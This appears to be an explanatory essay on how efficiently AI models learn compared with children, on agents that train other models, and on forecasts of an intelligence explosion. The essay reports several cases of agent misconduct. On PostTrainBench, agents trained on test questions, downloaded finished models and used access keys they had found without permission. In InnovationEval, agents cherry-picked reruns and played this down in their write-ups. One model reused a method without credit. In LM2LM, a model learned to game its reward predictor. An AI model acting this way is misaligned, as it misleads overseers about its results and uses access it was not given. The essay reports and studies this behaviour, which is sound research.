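Models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, giving "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" Children learn this although they seldom hear such questions. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of constructions like these and did barely better than chance at forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with the questions. BabyLM models also score below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and are much worse than children at recognising what a speaker implies.

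News reports in August 2026 that babies still learn better than AI were based on this gap rather than on a new experiment. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) drew on interviews in *MIT Technology Review*, where the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 trained on 30 million words produces nonsense. The comparison is fair for producing sentences, which BLiMP doesn't test, but GPT-2 is a 2019 design and one of the weaker learners in the table.

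### What might make the difference

Many researchers think that children learn quickly because they take part in what they are learning about. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Professor Rowland says that children seek out experiences by crawling toward toys, handling objects and pointing at whatever interests them. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, Joshua Tenenbaum stresses that people start out intelligent at simple things and build on them.

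Attempts in BabyLM to copy parts of how children learn have mostly been disappointing. Models learn grammar about equally well from transcripts of speech to children and from Wikipedia. Putting simple text first doesn't help consistently, although choosing what the model practises based on its own errors sometimes does. No entry in the 2024 round beat the organisers' own models at learning from text and images together. In 2025, the organisers let larger models teach small ones by correcting or grading their writing, but this worked less well overall than training on ordinary text. However, these methods imitate childhood only crudely, because a model trained on captions can't pick up a toy or ask what it is.

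Gwern doubts that choosing better experiences explains much of the human advantage, because children often choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random. Gwern is equally sceptical that the brain has a better learning rule. Researchers have proposed many rules that brain cells could plausibly follow, but none has beaten backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight in a neural network.

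Gwern's own explanation is openly speculative. The brain has an enormous number of connections for the small amount of data it receives, and Gwern suggests that it makes large, rough changes to them as it learns. Such a learner would remember few details and perform badly for a long time, but might eventually settle on general rules that work in new situations. Today's language models instead make many small changes over vast amounts of text and memorise a good deal of it. The explanation would fit the fact that people forget most of what they read, while a model can sometimes repeat a page it has seen once.

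The Chinchilla formula doesn't rule this out, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models trained in the usual way. Gwern proposes training models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps, on a small and varied collection of text, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises very high and then falls. If the idea is right, these models should do unusually well on arithmetic and on images altered to fool a neural network.

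## How learning speed affects AI systems that improve AI systems

A model that trains on its own output uses a method that people chose. In R-Zero, for example, researchers fixed the reward, the voting rule and the length of each round, and the model couldn't change any of them when its scores began to fall. AI agents can now do some of the researchers' work, including choosing data, writing training code, running it on another model and deciding what to try next. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of self-improvement, because the gains build up across systems instead of within one.

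An agent like this can get around some of the limits on a model's own training signal, because each experiment gives it a measured result from outside the model and it can look for new data or a better verifier. It might also find a better training method. SDPO, for example, reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. An agent that discovered such a method would speed up the training of every later model that used it.

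### Agents that fine-tune other models

*PostTrainBench* (March 2026) tests whether agents can fine-tune a base model on their own. An agent gets one of four small models, one of seven tests to prepare it for, and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. The tests cover mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the model developers' own fine-tuning produced smaller gains. That fine-tuning added about 28 points in science and 67 on GSM8K, a mathematics test, so science counts 2.4 times as much as GSM8K.

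Agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found.

In June, *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools and rules based on how experienced engineers prepare data, train, test and keep records. This raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6. The parts depended on one another. When the model to improve was Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6 with all the tools, 26.7 with none, and 20.2 with all but the training tools.

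*TrainExplorer* (2026) reported a higher score in November. Its agents choose strategies from a library of over 300 research papers and change one part of the training at a time, so they can tell what caused a gain or loss. In a test on the smallest model, removing the library lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5, and allowing several changes at once lowered it to 34.2.

In the table, Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model of the same name, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base models and their developers' fine-tuned versions each agent closed.

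| Agent | Model running it | Reported | Score | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | – | – | 7.5 | 0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 23.2 | 36% |
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 26.9 | 45% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 31.7 | 55% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | November 2026 | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 39.0 | 72% |
| Developers' versions | – | – | 51.1 | 100% |

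Small differences between papers mean little here. *TrainExplorer* lists Codex with GPT-5.4 at 19.0, about four points below the figure from Yu and colleagues. That gap is about as large as AutoTrainess's whole gain with the same model, which was 3.7 points.

The comparison with the developers' versions is also uneven. Developers had far more computing power and wanted a model that could do many things, while each agent prepared its model for a single test. TrainExplorer's models scored 92% on tool use, compared with 85% for the developers' versions, but only 11% on AIME 2025, where the developers' versions scored 29%. The agents also rely heavily on published methods, so these scores are weak evidence about whether they can invent new ones.

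### The cost of testing an idea

Checking the answer to a mathematics problem takes almost no computation, but the only sure way to check a new training method is to train a model with it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one such test takes 45 GPU-hours, or about $640 at the paper's prices, for a model with only 486 million weights. Using reinforcement learning to teach an agent to propose better ideas might take 100 updates, each with 32 research situations and eight proposals per situation. Testing all 25,600 proposals would take over 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

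In October, Lin and colleagues released LM2LM, a method that replaces most real experiments with predictions. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model proposes changes to the way a small language model trains. GPT-6 Sol reads the records of earlier experiments and predicts how much each change would help, and the Qwen model receives these predictions as rewards. At three points in the run, Lin and colleagues tested the proposals with the highest predictions and added the real results to the records. The Qwen model learned from about 24,600 proposals, with only 200 real experiments.

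The real results kept the predictions useful. Without them, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than random guessing, as the Qwen model learned to write proposals that the predictor rated too highly. Accuracy was still 61% at the end of a longer run that included real results.

Lin and colleagues then tested the trained Qwen model on new tasks by running its proposals. Its proposals for ordinary language models lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered it by 0.006, even though its prompt included the records of 300 experiments. GPT-6 Sol had supplied the predictions that the Qwen model learned from, so it seems to judge research ideas better than it produces them.

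LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol with the records in only 52% of these research situations, so much of its average lead comes from larger gains in some of them. About 39% of its proposals made the small model worse.

An agent can also use less compute by choosing its experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this in October on eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data. The model being tested designs the experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Every model and person uses the same coding agent. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The expert figure for each task is the best of at least two attempts by people with research experience in the area.

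Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts', ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled every 14.6 months. New models are therefore reaching a good result much sooner, but their final results are improving far more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear scores, which many research questions don't have.

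### Discovering a new training method

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, agents try to invent a training method. Owen and Bye (2026) reported the first results on October 9 in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Owen and Bye compared the models' gains with those of SDPO, a method neither model had seen.

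Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, so at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method brought no improvement.

Both agents exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. The agents' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

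Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. These agents evidently have trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out. But InnovationEval has used only one paper so far, so it can't show how often they would fail on others.

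*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reached a similar conclusion in July. An agent worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprinted Nature Portfolio article, reports that the agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing per paper. It scored 2 out of 6 on one paper and 1 out of 6 on the other. The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed.

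The better results on TasteVal may come from its clear scores, which an agent can use to check whether each experiment helped. In open-ended research, the agent has to decide what counts as progress. The models may also explain part of the difference, since Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8.

### Whether a need for data would stop the acceleration

If agents learn to invent better training methods, those methods could produce better agents, and progress might keep speeding up without more hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay published in September, considers whether AI's need for large amounts of data would prevent one. Its argument runs as follows:

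1. AI can match human researchers while still learning less efficiently. Forethought sets the point of parity where a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. AI could get there through greater numbers, speed and knowledge.
2. New techniques will lack a large body of human writing. Models understand the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. A technique that AI has just invented would come with only a few write-ups, so AI may use it less well. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax.
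3. High-quality data will be harder to get. Developers now improve their data by drawing on human experts, but models that surpass those experts will have to construct better examples themselves.
4. Companies can pay these costs. Models can write many varied examples of a new technique, much as EntiGraph did for a small set of documents, and researchers can make training more sample-efficient.
5. The costs affect every stage about equally. Each stage takes longer than it otherwise would, but it can still be shorter than the one before.

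Forethought illustrates the last step with an explosion in which AI would go from human-level to somewhat superhuman in four months, then reach superintelligence in one more. The extra delays might lengthen these stages to 6 months and 1.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time.

The last step depends on the costs not growing too quickly. Suppose each stage would take a fraction q of the time of the previous one, and the costs multiply the length of stage n by cₙ. The length of each stage, as a fraction of the one before, is then:

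q × cₙ₊₁ / cₙ

Progress accelerates as long as this is below 1. If c is 1.5 at every stage, it cancels out and the acceleration is unchanged, as Forethought argues. If c rises, the result depends on how strong the initial acceleration was. In Forethought's example, q is 0.25, so c would have to quadruple from one stage to the next to stop the acceleration. The table uses an invented case with weaker acceleration, where q is 0.8.

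| Extra costs | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 8 months | 6.4 months | 5.1 months |
| c stays at 1.5 | 15 months | 12 months | 9.6 months | 7.7 months |
| c starts at 1.5 and rises 30% per stage | 15 months | 15.6 months | 16.2 months | 16.9 months |

New techniques could plausibly become harder for models to learn, because they may build on earlier ones that AI also invented, and human writing would then cover less and less of what a model needs to know. They could also become easier to learn, because a more sample-efficient training method would help with every later technique. Forethought expects this to happen eventually, but agents would have to find such a method while they still learn slowly.

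Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Forethought notes that data may get gradually harder to improve as it approaches human quality. If so, the past rate of progress already includes this slowdown, and progress could accelerate more than expected once models pass human quality. Forethought thinks the difficulty is more likely to appear fairly suddenly, when human examples run out.

### Data and computing as limits

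Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, takes the opposing view in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He says a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion because models need data to master research. Forethought agrees that this could significantly delay parity, since companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgment. Models do seem weak at such judgment. On TASTE, a test from Anthropic's fellows program in which models compare pairs of AI safety research proposals, Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

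Some critics add that sample efficiency can't help with skills that have no data. Forethought replies that companies could collect the data, since 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience in a job. Recording would work better for common jobs than for skills that few people have.

Computing may be a tighter limit than data. Suppose a company suddenly has ten times as much research labor but the same number of chips. If labor and computing contribute equally to progress, research speeds up by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. If computing accounts for two-thirds, the speedup is only the cube root of ten, or about 2.2 times. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the two-thirds figure and finds that it cuts the returns to software research about threefold, to below the level needed for progress to keep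 accelerating. Forethought thinks a limit on computing could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, particularly if some new methods only work in larger training runs.

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate algorithmic progress, which usually means reaching the same ability with less computation. Such progress doesn't require learning from less data, and Forethought considers it unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. Forethought also finds it plausible that much of the measured progress came from better data instead of better learning methods.

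### Forecasts by Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, whose June essay put the human advantage in data at close to a million-fold, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026) changed that forecast in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

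Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2024, models could solve almost no problems in a high-school competition. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million award. Patel argues that AI research suits these strengths even better, because AI companies care much more about whether a change works than about theory. Patel also cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the increase to the company's use of AI.

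The comparison with mathematics leaves out that checking a training method takes far more resources than checking a proof. METR's finding is about the kind of task that agents do well on in TasteVal, so it doesn't contradict the agents' poor results on open-ended research.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 24, 2026), Patel says that models still lack learning abilities that people have, and that this makes them less productive at work. The new forecast depends on AI becoming good enough at research to overcome such weaknesses, rather than on models already learning as well as people.

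In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 27, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argues the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is ten years after Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts, but full automation may be harder to reach.
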